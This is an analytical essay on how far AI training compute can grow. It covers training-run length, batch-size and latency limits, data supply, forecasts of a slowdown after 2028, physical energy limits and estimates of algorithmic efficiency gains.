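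Epoch AI's later estimate leaves out budgets for the same reason. It assumes that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35x a year and that algorithms improve 3x a year. This gives g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2). If runs keep lengthening at the past rate, they will reach that length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

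A run somewhat longer than the best length still achieves most of the maximum. By the same formula, a one-year run achieves 94% of it, an 18-month run 70% and a two-year run 46%. This fits another analysis, in which Epoch AI treats one year as the practical limit and expects the trend to reach it around March 2029. Other pressures favor shorter runs. Hardware fails, competitors release products on short cycles, and a developer who rents chips can wait and use more of them for less time.

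The limit on training time would rise if progress elsewhere slowed. If algorithms stopped improving and chips kept improving at their current pace, the best length for a training run would be 3.3 years.

Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through hardware. Without the 1.4x a year from longer runs, growth falls from 4.8x a year to about 3.4x, and a tenfold increase takes about 22 months instead of 18. Over five years, developers would complete 2.7 tenfold increases instead of 3.4. If runs stopped getting longer in May 2027, a run of 2e29 FLOP would arrive about half a year later than on the old trend.

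Each tenfold scale-up may take even longer than 22 months. Epoch AI estimated how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in exactly one year, and found that this grew 3.2x a year, or one scale-up every 24 months. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power used for frontier runs grows only about 2.4x a year, which would mean one every 32 months. These figures don't fully agree, because growth of 2.4x in hardware and 1.4x in run length explains only 3.4x of the 4.8x. A likely reason is that only 19 of the 42 models in the analysis have a known training time.

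Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by training across several at once, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Longer runs would add little. On Epoch AI's trend, a frontier run in late 2026 lasts about seven months. Extending it to a year would be a one-time gain that multiplies compute by 1.7, less than a quarter of a scale-up.

### Why training has to happen in sequence

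A model trains in steps. In each step, it processes a batch of tokens, and the training software averages the corrections computed from those tokens and updates the parameters once. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. The number of steps is the total number of training tokens divided by the batch size.

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps and let more chips work at the same time. While batches are small, enlarging them doesn't require more training data. *Power Lines* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed to reach the same quality. This works because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best correction to the model, and more tokens make the estimate more accurate. Once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more tokens to the batch helps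 little.

The batch size at which this happens is the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier work:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, each step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91%. The developer then processes ten times as many tokens per step but makes only 1.8 times the progress.

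Each step also contains a sequence of its own. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The calculation passes forward through all of them, then backward to work out the corrections. However many chips share the work, every layer takes a minimum time, because chips need a few microseconds to start a calculation and exchange results. This latency leads to a simple condition:

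number of steps × minimum time per step ≤ length of the run

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works this out for a three-month run, using the "Chinchilla" rule that training makes the best use of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter.

- A model with 120 layers performs two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or 480 in sequence.
- At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
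- Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion steps.
- With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 7.3 quadrillion tokens, which suits a model of roughly 370 trillion parameters.
- 6 × parameters × tokens gives 1.6e31 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds up to 2e31.

That is 4.6 tenfold increases beyond Grok 4. Under the same assumptions, a run of 2e29 FLOP, the central estimate for 2030, would have a minimum length of only about ten days, so latency would not prevent it.

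### Where efficiency falls before the wall

Chips start to sit idle at much smaller scales. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. It stays busy only if it reuses each number many times, which requires large matrices. When a developer spreads a run over more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and spends more time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

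Epoch AI estimates that these losses become serious at around 2e28 FLOP for a three-month run, which is 1.6 scale-ups beyond Grok 4. Newer chips don't necessarily raise the threshold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it is 3e28 FLOP for servers with the older A100 and 2e28 for those with the H100, because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its memory and network connections.

A developer can exceed this threshold by spending more. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, utilization beyond it typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips still do about five times as much work. Once training reaches the latency wall, adding chips no longer increases the amount of work done.

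The threshold also depends on the assumed training time and network speed. It rises with the square of the run's length, so a nine-month run could stay efficient up to about 2e29 FLOP. Nvidia's SuperPOD system has 4.5 times the network bandwidth between servers, which removes the bandwidth problem in the calculation. Latency then becomes the first cause of lost efficiency, at around 3e30 FLOP.

### Why two studies put the wall in different places

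The latency range in Epoch AI's 2024 ceiling study, 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, is 3.8 to 5.3 scale-ups beyond Grok 4. The result of 2e31 lies inside that range, but the agreement is partly luck. The largest possible run is proportional to the square of this ratio:

(batch size × run length) ÷ (number of layers × delay per layer)

The studies chose very different values for all four. The table compares the three-month calculation with one example from the 2024 study. The number of layers in that example is inferred from its other figures.

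| | Three-month study | Nine-month example | Effect on the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 3 months | 9 months | 9 times larger |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 225 times larger |
| Delay per layer, per step | 36 microseconds | 400 microseconds | about 120 times smaller |
| Layers | 120 | about 700 | about 35 times smaller |
| Largest run | 2e31 FLOP | 7e30 FLOP | 2 to 3 times smaller |

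The longer run and larger batch would together raise the limit about 2,000-fold, but longer delays and more layers cancel the gain. The delays are longer because the nine-month example includes communication between servers on a standard network, which takes more time as the number of servers grows. The batch of 60 million tokens is a rumored figure for GPT-4. The final range of 3e30 to 1e32 also depends on the assumption that developers can increase the batch size in proportion to the cube root of model size.

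That assumption matters more than any other, and newer work suggests it was too cautious. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows in step with model size, so the assumption implies that batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.33. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a power of 0.5, or square-root growth, as the standard finding. Zhang and colleagues found 0.47 in 2024. When Epoch AI put their formula into its model, the point where efficiency starts to fall rose from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOP.

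The optimal batch size is the one that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) lists powers between 0.38 and 0.69 for its growth from other research and finds 0.57 himself. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the optimal batch size from the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between speed and data. Still, all these powers imply faster growth than the studies of the wall assumed.

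For a run on one quadrillion tokens, the formulas of Schaipp and of Zhang and colleagues both give a batch of about 200 million tokens, 50 times the size assumed in the 2e31 estimate. If the number of layers stayed the same, a batch that large would raise the wall by more than three scale-ups. But both formulas come from much smaller runs. When Schaipp fitted a simple formula directly to the data and left out the largest runs, the exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47. At one quadrillion tokens, that change reduces the batch from about 270 million tokens to 66 million.

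The other ways around this limit look harder. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could add two scale-ups at most. Models with fewer layers would also help, but researchers have published little on how much this would reduce their quality.

Training across distant sites adds another delay to each step. Epoch AI considered data centers on an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber around the United States, where sharing the corrections takes at least 110 milliseconds. At that speed, a 300-day run has time for at most about 240 million steps. This allows 6e31 FLOP with 60 million tokens per batch, but only about 3e29 with 4 million, barely above the 2030 estimate. The amount of data the links can carry also limits training. Epoch AI expects capacity between sites to allow 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP by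 2030, and adding fiber is cheap compared with the chips.

### How much data there is

Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters equal tokens divided by 20, so the largest run that makes good use of a dataset is

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore needs about 3.2 times as much data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. The total could be as low as 100 trillion for existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Training once on all 500 trillion tokens would allow a run of about 8e28 FLOP, 2.2 tenfold increases beyond Grok 4.

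Images and video add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet, and assumes that an efficient system could encode each image or second as the equivalent of 22 text tokens, for a total of 440 trillion. On Epoch AI's central figures, adding these to the text nearly doubles the number of tokens, which allows a run about 3.5 times as large, or half a scale-up. Epoch AI suggests a larger gain than these figures support, saying that images and video could each contribute as much as text and so allow runs ten times larger. Audio would add only 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

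Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be usable by 2030, after allowing for quality and repeated use of the same data. Its range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP comes from this estimate. For the high end, it made generous assumptions. It started with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, assumed the total would double by 2030, discarded 80% as poor quality and counted the rest ten times.

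Developers are training on a quickly growing share of the available text. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that training datasets had been growing 2.7x a year. The largest datasets disclosed that spring held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, the largest datasets would reach 500 trillion tokens in late 2027.

### Why sparse models need more

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. A sparse model can match the quality of an ordinary, "dense" model with less compute, but it needs more data. In measurements published in January 2025, a model using one in eight of its parameters trained best on about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model using one in 32 trained best on about six times as many.

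The usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may also be too low for current datasets, since Meta measured an optimum of 40 for Llama 3. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter. The table shows how much data different runs would need at that ratio.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Scale-ups beyond Grok 4 | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse, 120 | Sparse, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
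| 5e27 | 1.0 | 130 trillion | 320 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 5e28 | 2.0 | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2e29 | 2.6 | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |
| 5e29 | 3.0 | 1,300 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 4,500 trillion |

Developers can train on the same text more than once. A 2023 experiment found that about five passes worked nearly as well as five times as much new text, and that up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. But if only a fifth of the web's 500 trillion tokens is good enough, a 2e29 FLOP run would need 28 passes over that text for a very sparse model and about eight for a dense one. The experiment also used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. Repeating much larger datasets may help less, because they already contain the same facts many times in different words.

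With a fixed amount of data, moving from 20 to 240 tokens per parameter makes the largest efficient run 12 times smaller, a loss of 1.1 tenfold scale-ups. That would cut the low end of Epoch AI's range from 6e28 to 5e27 FLOP. A developer short of data could exceed this limit by building a denser model, or a larger one trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and accepting a less efficient use of compute. The ratio of 240 combines results from different models and datasets, and nobody has shown that it holds for runs this large.

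### Data that models make themselves

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. This may help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and software can run them and keep those that pass the tests. Where nobody can check the results reliably, errors can build up and later models may get worse.

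Generating the data also takes compute. Epoch AI considered a model that produces training text for a successor with ten times its training compute. Earlier research suggested that a model that uses ten times the usual compute per answer to reason step by step performs about as well as one with ten times the training compute. On that basis, generating the data would take roughly as much compute as training on it. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would have half of it left for the final run, a loss of 0.3 of a tenfold scale-up. Epoch AI called this very speculative, since nobody had shown it working for a frontier model.

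Reinforcement learning has since made a version of this common practice. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. People supply the problems and a way to check the answers, while the model writes the long chains of reasoning it learns from. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that compute could therefore keep growing even if the supply of human data grew much more slowly. It expects that human text might run out by 2030 but data as a whole won't.

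That conclusion is strongest for mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. In other fields, developers need experts or real experiments to judge them, and neither gets cheaper as fast as computing does. It is also uncertain whether reinforcement learning will keep improving models as developers spend more on it. The supply of text therefore limits the size of training runs less than it seemed to in 2024, but a shortage of good problems and reliable checks could still reduce what the extra compute achieves.

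## When fast growth ends, and where physics stops it

Shortages of power, chips, money or data would slow the growth of training compute but wouldn't end it. A company with a flat budget still has to replace worn-out chips, and the new ones do more work for the same price. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI, divides past growth into two parts. Spending on computing hardware rose about 2.5x a year over the last decade, and the computation a dollar buys has risen about 1.5x a year for six decades. Together these give 3.75x a year, close to the growth of the largest training runs. If spending levels off, the 1.5x a year from cheaper computation remains.

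### The growth rate without rising budgets

As before, a tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years, where the growth rate g is now the yearly gain in operations per dollar times the yearly growth in spending.

| Operations per dollar, per year | Spending per year | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.5x | 1.8 |
| 1.49x | grows 3% | 5.4 |
| 1.49x | flat | 5.8 |
| 1.4x | grows 3% | 6.3 |
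| 1.4x | flat | 6.8 |
| 1.2x | flat | 12.6 |

The rows with 3% growth assume that AI budgets grow as fast as an ordinary economy, which makes little difference. In each of the middle four rows, a scale-up takes five to seven years, compared with 17 to 20 months at the recent pace.

The last row matters because nothing guarantees the 1.4x. Chipmakers pay for research out of sales, and each generation of chips has cost more to develop than the one before. If sales stopped growing, research budgets probably would too, and chips might improve more slowly just when developers depended most on that improvement.

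### Nesov's forecast

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates when growth might slow by comparing the machines used to train three generations of models.

- In 2022, about 24,000 A100 chips trained GPT-4, with a combined peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s.
- In 2024, the largest systems had about 100,000 H100 chips and 1e20 FLOP/s. They cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings and networks.
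- In 2026, the Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 1.1e21 FLOP/s, for $22 billion to $28 billion.

Computing power therefore grew about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year, and the cost of a system grew 2.35x a year. If both trends continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach, unless AI had become far more capable by then.

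If spending stops rising at $140 billion, growth falls from 3.55x a year to 1.4x, and each tenfold increase takes 3.7 times as long. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, or 3.3 tenfold increases in six years. The next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Nesov's forecast depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success before about 2029, and he gives two reasons why it might not. Natural text runs short at about the same time, and reinforcement learning may add less than it seems to. For the second reason, he cites a study that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable,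 in which case the original model limits what the training can achieve.

Several readers disputed the rate of 1.4x a year. One pointed out that Nvidia's high profit margins would shrink in a stagnant market, so computing would get cheaper faster. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, and removing them would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. Another reader started from the supply of chips. If production grows 1.3x a year and chips improve 1.2x a year, compute grows 1.56x a year. A tenfold increase then takes 5.2 years, and the second 2,000-fold increase is complete by about 2045. Nesov later reached the same date by assuming that the richest AI companies of 2050 would spend about three times as much as those of the late 2020s.

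So the two methods differ by only five years, but they share the assumption that chips keep improving steadily for two decades.

### What 2026 has added

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) projects the largest training runs year by year. The projection covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It assumes three months of training at 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. No developer has confirmed the figure for 2026.

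| Year of model | Power for the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth over the year before | Scale-ups beyond Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | | 0.4 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 4.6x | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 3.3x | 1.6 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 4.0x | 2.2 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | 1.3x | 2.3 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 2.2x | 2.6 |

Growth averages about 4x a year until 2029 and 1.7x a year after that. The largest run would still reach Epoch AI's headline figure of 2e29 FLOP, but about two years later than on the old trend.

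The reason for the projected slowdown has changed. In 2025 Nesov expected money to run out. The newer projection starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much AI hardware the world will have. A leading company's own capacity is projected to triple to 10 GW by the end of 2027, then grow to only 17, 28 and 40 GW in the following years. The 2030 training run is barely larger than the 2029 run because the newest machines are used to serve customers, which leaves the older ones for training.

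Money looks less scarce than it did in 2025. Amazon's capital spending for 2026 alone exceeds the $140 billion that Nesov thought borderline for a 2028 system. But a single $770 billion system would take two-thirds of what Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend in 2027.

Newer evidence on reinforcement learning also counts against the 2025 forecast. Genewein and colleagues list work that AI systems have done since then, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that software can check, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Nesov has since concluded that reinforcement learning does more than bring out existing abilities. These successes are in mathematics and programming, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

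Construction data support the forecast better. The largest site under construction should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, so a 3 GW run that year would need more than one site. The computing power of chips sold has been growing about 2.5x a year, well below 4x a year.

A slowdown in compute growth would also take time to show in the models. One reader of Nesov's 2025 post estimated that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the hardware they already have.

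### Ord's forecast

The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, but because of how much developers gain from additional compute rather than how much they can buy. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord 2025) argues that reinforcement learning ("RL") mainly teaches models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. Longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses the model, whereas better pretraining improves every later answer. Ord also thinks that growth in pretraining compute has stalled. By his account, OpenAI's leading model nearly three years after GPT-4 had used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-4.

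According to Epoch AI's summary of Ord's argument, it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

The date comes from how much reinforcement learning could still grow before further growth required much more total compute. Ord thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and then tenfold again. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1, the total is 1.1. The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning less than doubles the total, to 2, and the second raises it to 11. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore takes only a tenfold increase in total training compute,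 most of it in the second step. After that, every further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning requires nearly a tenfold increase in the total.

Ord believed that GPT-4.5 had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and inferred that companies could afford the second increase. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4.5 at only three times GPT-4's compute. But Grok 4 used more than 20 times as much as GPT-4, so Ord's conclusion still holds.

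Developers seem to have used up the first, cheap increase. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year, the later stages of training, often reinforcement learning, have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute. That fits Ord's timing.

His claim about poor returns is less secure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin. Genewein and colleagues cite measurements that support the first objection, showing that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. An expensive way of getting good answers may therefore become affordable within a year or two, although a falling price for existing capabilities doesn't show that the next improvement will be cheap.

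Ord's forecast is about AI progress, so it doesn't directly change how many scale-ups hardware allows. If the forecast is right, developers could pay for fewer of them, and each one might change capability less. The forecast is for 2027 and hasn't yet been tested.

### Could AI pay for its own hardware?

Both forecasts assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first. The opposing argument is that AI could do enough valuable work to fund and build the next generation of hardware, raising the ceiling before anyone reached it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and, together with robots, building more chips. The last two affect hardware, and they can keep training compute growing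 at its present pace only if four conditions hold.

AI must be able to do a large share of paid work. Genewein and colleagues consider this possible within a decade or so, but they also take seriously the view that advanced AI will be a "normal technology" whose effects are no larger than those of the internet. AI companies' revenue is growing very fast because customers value the products, but this isn't yet evidence that AI is raising the output of the whole economy by much.

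The people who receive the extra income must then invest it in computing. Some economic models imply that they should invest enormous sums. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the optimal AI investment today is $25 trillion, though Epoch AI itself calls that result dubious. Investors have been more cautious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

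Even a booming economy would not bring compute growth back to 4x a year. Suppose that AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, far above any rate recorded for the world as a whole, and that spending on computing stayed a constant share of output. With chips improving 1.4x a year, compute would grow 1.8x a year, and a scale-up would take 3.8 years instead of 6.8. If AI also made chips improve as much in one year as they now do in two, or 1.96x, a scale-up would take 2.5 years. At today's rate of chip improvement, spending would have to nearly triple every year for compute to grow 4x a year.

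Spending on computing can grow faster than world output for a while by taking a larger share of it. The four largest technology companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 0.6% of world output. Raising that share to 10% would multiply spending by about 16, enough to buy a one-time gain of 1.2 tenfold increases in compute at constant prices.

Turning the money into hardware also takes time. Building a new chip factory takes four to five years, so factories funded by an AI-driven boom that began in 2029 would open around 2033 or 2034, after the slowdown in Nesov's projection had begun. Epoch AI says robots might speed up construction and AI systems might improve project designs, but calls this very speculative. AI-designed chips could help sooner, because existing factories can make them.

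The best reason to doubt a slowdown around 2029 is probably that investors don't have to wait for the growth to appear before they spend. The record spending of 2026 is largely a bet on future income, and if investors keep making such bets, new factories could open earlier.

Finally, each round of improvement must make the next one at least as easy. The rising cost of chip research is some reason to doubt that it will. If it does, growth can become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the total gets larger. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, obstacles normally slow growth long before it becomes extreme, so the curve ends up S-shaped. They don't claim to know when that would happen with AI, because nothing comparable has happened before.

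The argument is a good reason to think that the slow phase might be short, or that growth might slow less than Nesov expects. It is a weaker reason to think that growth in training compute will never slow, because that requires all four conditions to hold within the next few years.

### Landauer's limit

If AI did remove the economic limits, physical ones would remain. The best known concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

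minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9e-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5e20 erasures (Sharma 2026, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*).

Ordinary arithmetic erases information. A chip that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 can't recover the two inputs. Forethought uses this loss to convert Landauer's limit into a limit on FLOP per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and gives out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Rounding up to 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps gives a limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 1e13, so the remaining gain is a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 tenfold increases.

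That figure depends on two uncertain inputs. The first, ten bit erasures per operation, is close to the theoretical minimum. Sharma notes that one FLOP changes many bits inside a real circuit, and if a practical design erased 1,000 bits, only 4.5 tenfold increases would be left. The second, 1e13 FLOP per joule, is a chip's peak efficiency. For real workloads, which include waiting, moving data and cooling, Sharma uses 1e12. Starting from that lower efficiency puts the limit ten times further away, though some of those losses would persist with any chip.

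Reversible computing could in principle go beyond the limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each calculation backward, so it doesn't have to erase bits at every step. Colder chips would use less energy per erasure, but cooling them takes energy too. Neither approach has produced a practical AI chip.

The human brain gives some reason to think that large efficiency gains are possible well before the limit. It runs on about 20 watts, and Sharma puts its efficiency at 5e13 to 5e15 operations per joule, 50 to 5,000 times that of today's chips in real use. The range is wide because researchers disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain.

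### The steps that remain, and when they could come

Computation can grow through chips that do more with each joule and through making more chips, which use more energy. Forethought, citing Epoch AI, estimates that chips of the present kind could still become about 200 times as efficient. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says more cautiously that they could improve at least 50-fold. Forethought uses energy to estimate how far chip production could expand. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when it wrote, and that share could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, and solar collectors in space could increase it a billionfold more.

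The next table adds rough dates. They are simple extrapolations rather than Forethought's own forecasts.

| Source of growth | Tenfold increases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips of the present kind | 1.7 to 2.3 | 12 to 16 years if efficiency grows 1.4x a year |
| New kinds of chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 4 more | a further 29 years at the same rate |
| AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold | 2 | 14 years at 1.4x a year |
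| Solar power across the Earth | 3.5 | 270 years at 3% a year, 31 years at 30% |
| Solar power in space | 9 | no meaningful estimate |

The first and third rows could plausibly happen by the early 2040s. Developers know roughly how to make today's kinds of chips more efficient, and AI's electricity use is already rising quickly. If American AI data centers reach 50 GW by 2030, they alone will use more than 1% of the world's electricity. Other electricity users would resist a rise from there to 10% or 30%, but it wouldn't require any new technology.

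The rest is much less certain. Nobody has a design for a chip that approaches Landauer's limit, so the 29-year figure depends on inventors finding entirely new technologies as regularly as engineers have improved the existing one. If the 3,000-fold expansion of solar power starts from the 2e13 watts of energy people use now, it would mean capturing roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sharma uses a lower figure for the planet, about 500 times present consumption, which removes 0.8 of a tenfold increase. Reaching either level this century would require an economy that grows many times faster than today's.

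The two more likely sources add up to about four tenfold increases in the world's computing capacity. If the largest training run also used 25% of that capacity, up from 2.5% in 2025, its compute could increase tenfold about five times. Slow growth would produce a similar increase anyway. Starting from Nesov's projected run of 2031, growth of 1.4x a year would put the largest run 4.0 tenfold increases beyond Grok 4 in 2040 and 5.4 in 2050. The 2050 figure would be 4.1 at 1.2x a year and 6.3 at 1.56x.

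The middle path would become difficult toward the end, because it needs about 600 times as much compute in 2050 as in 2031 for the same money. If chips stopped at 200 times their present efficiency, efficiency could rise only about 37-fold after 2031, and the 2050 run would draw 16 times as much power as the 2031 run, or nearly 180 GW. Electricity would then be a large part of the cost, so operations per dollar could hardly keep rising 1.4x a year. Without a new kind of chip, even the slow growth of this phase would probably weaken further in the 2040s.

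Faster growth would reach the physical limits much sooner. Together, Landauer's limit and solar power on Earth leave room for about 12 tenfold increases in capacity. Those would take 80 years at 1.4x a year, 20 years at 4x and 12 years at 10x. Sharma projects growth of 10x a year from 2026 to 2035. Even if the energy used for training rose 100- to 1,000-fold, that growth would require chips to reach 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP per joule, at or near the limit for ordinary computing. Growth at the historical rate of 3.5x a year would need chips about 100 times as efficient by 2035, but at their historical rate of improvement, 1.4x a year, they would be only 21 times as efficient. The historical trend is therefore unlikely to last until 2035 unless chips improve faster than they have so far.

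These limits apply to all the computing in the world, but a single training run would probably reach a different limit first. Communication delays could cap a three-month run at around 2e31 FLOP, which is 4.6 scale-ups beyond Grok 4. Growth of 1.4x a year would reach that cap in about 2044. Larger batches might raise it by another three scale-ups. If they don't, developers could keep adding computing capacity for decades without being able to use it all to train one model.

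## Effective compute: gains in capability without more hardware

A ceiling on hardware limits how much arithmetic goes into a model, but it doesn't directly limit how capable the model is. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so each year they can reach a given level of capability with less compute. Effective compute puts both kinds of progress on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

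The best-known estimate is that efficiency improves 3x a year. At that rate, a run of 1e26 FLOP would have as much effective compute as a run of 3e26 FLOP a year earlier. Effective compute would rise tenfold every 2.1 years (1 ÷ log₁₀ 3) even if nobody built a larger cluster.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses OpenAI's models to calculate an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

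The definition works less well for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. By the formula, that is a gain of more than 30x, but the developer has only reproduced capabilities that a larger training run had already achieved.

### How researchers measure efficiency gains

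The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers only pretraining, using models from 2012 to 2023. A later recalculation gave a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could bias the result substantially in either direction.

Most benchmarks also become too easy within a year or two, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to get around this.

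1. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the score follows an S-shaped curve on either side. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models.
2. They assumed that capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168.
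3. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The last step divides by k, so a small error in k has a large effect on the result. Only 12 models determine k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, while using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x. The full range of estimates runs from 1x to 50x a year.

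In the same study, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would still have added about 0.3 with training compute fixed. This suggests that a complete halt in hardware growth would slow progress by a little under half. The 0.3 figure has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the slowdown could be anywhere from about a tenth to four-fifths.

Much higher estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after the first model reaches it. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate is 16x a year and a weighted average is about 60x. MIRI's overall estimate, which also accounts for other studies, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

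This measures catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is possible and can distill the leader's model. The trend lines are also based on very few models, and the rates for individual capability levels range from 2x to 30,000x.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the benchmark study, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. When MIRI removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers tune newer models to benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. But he agrees that 3x is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

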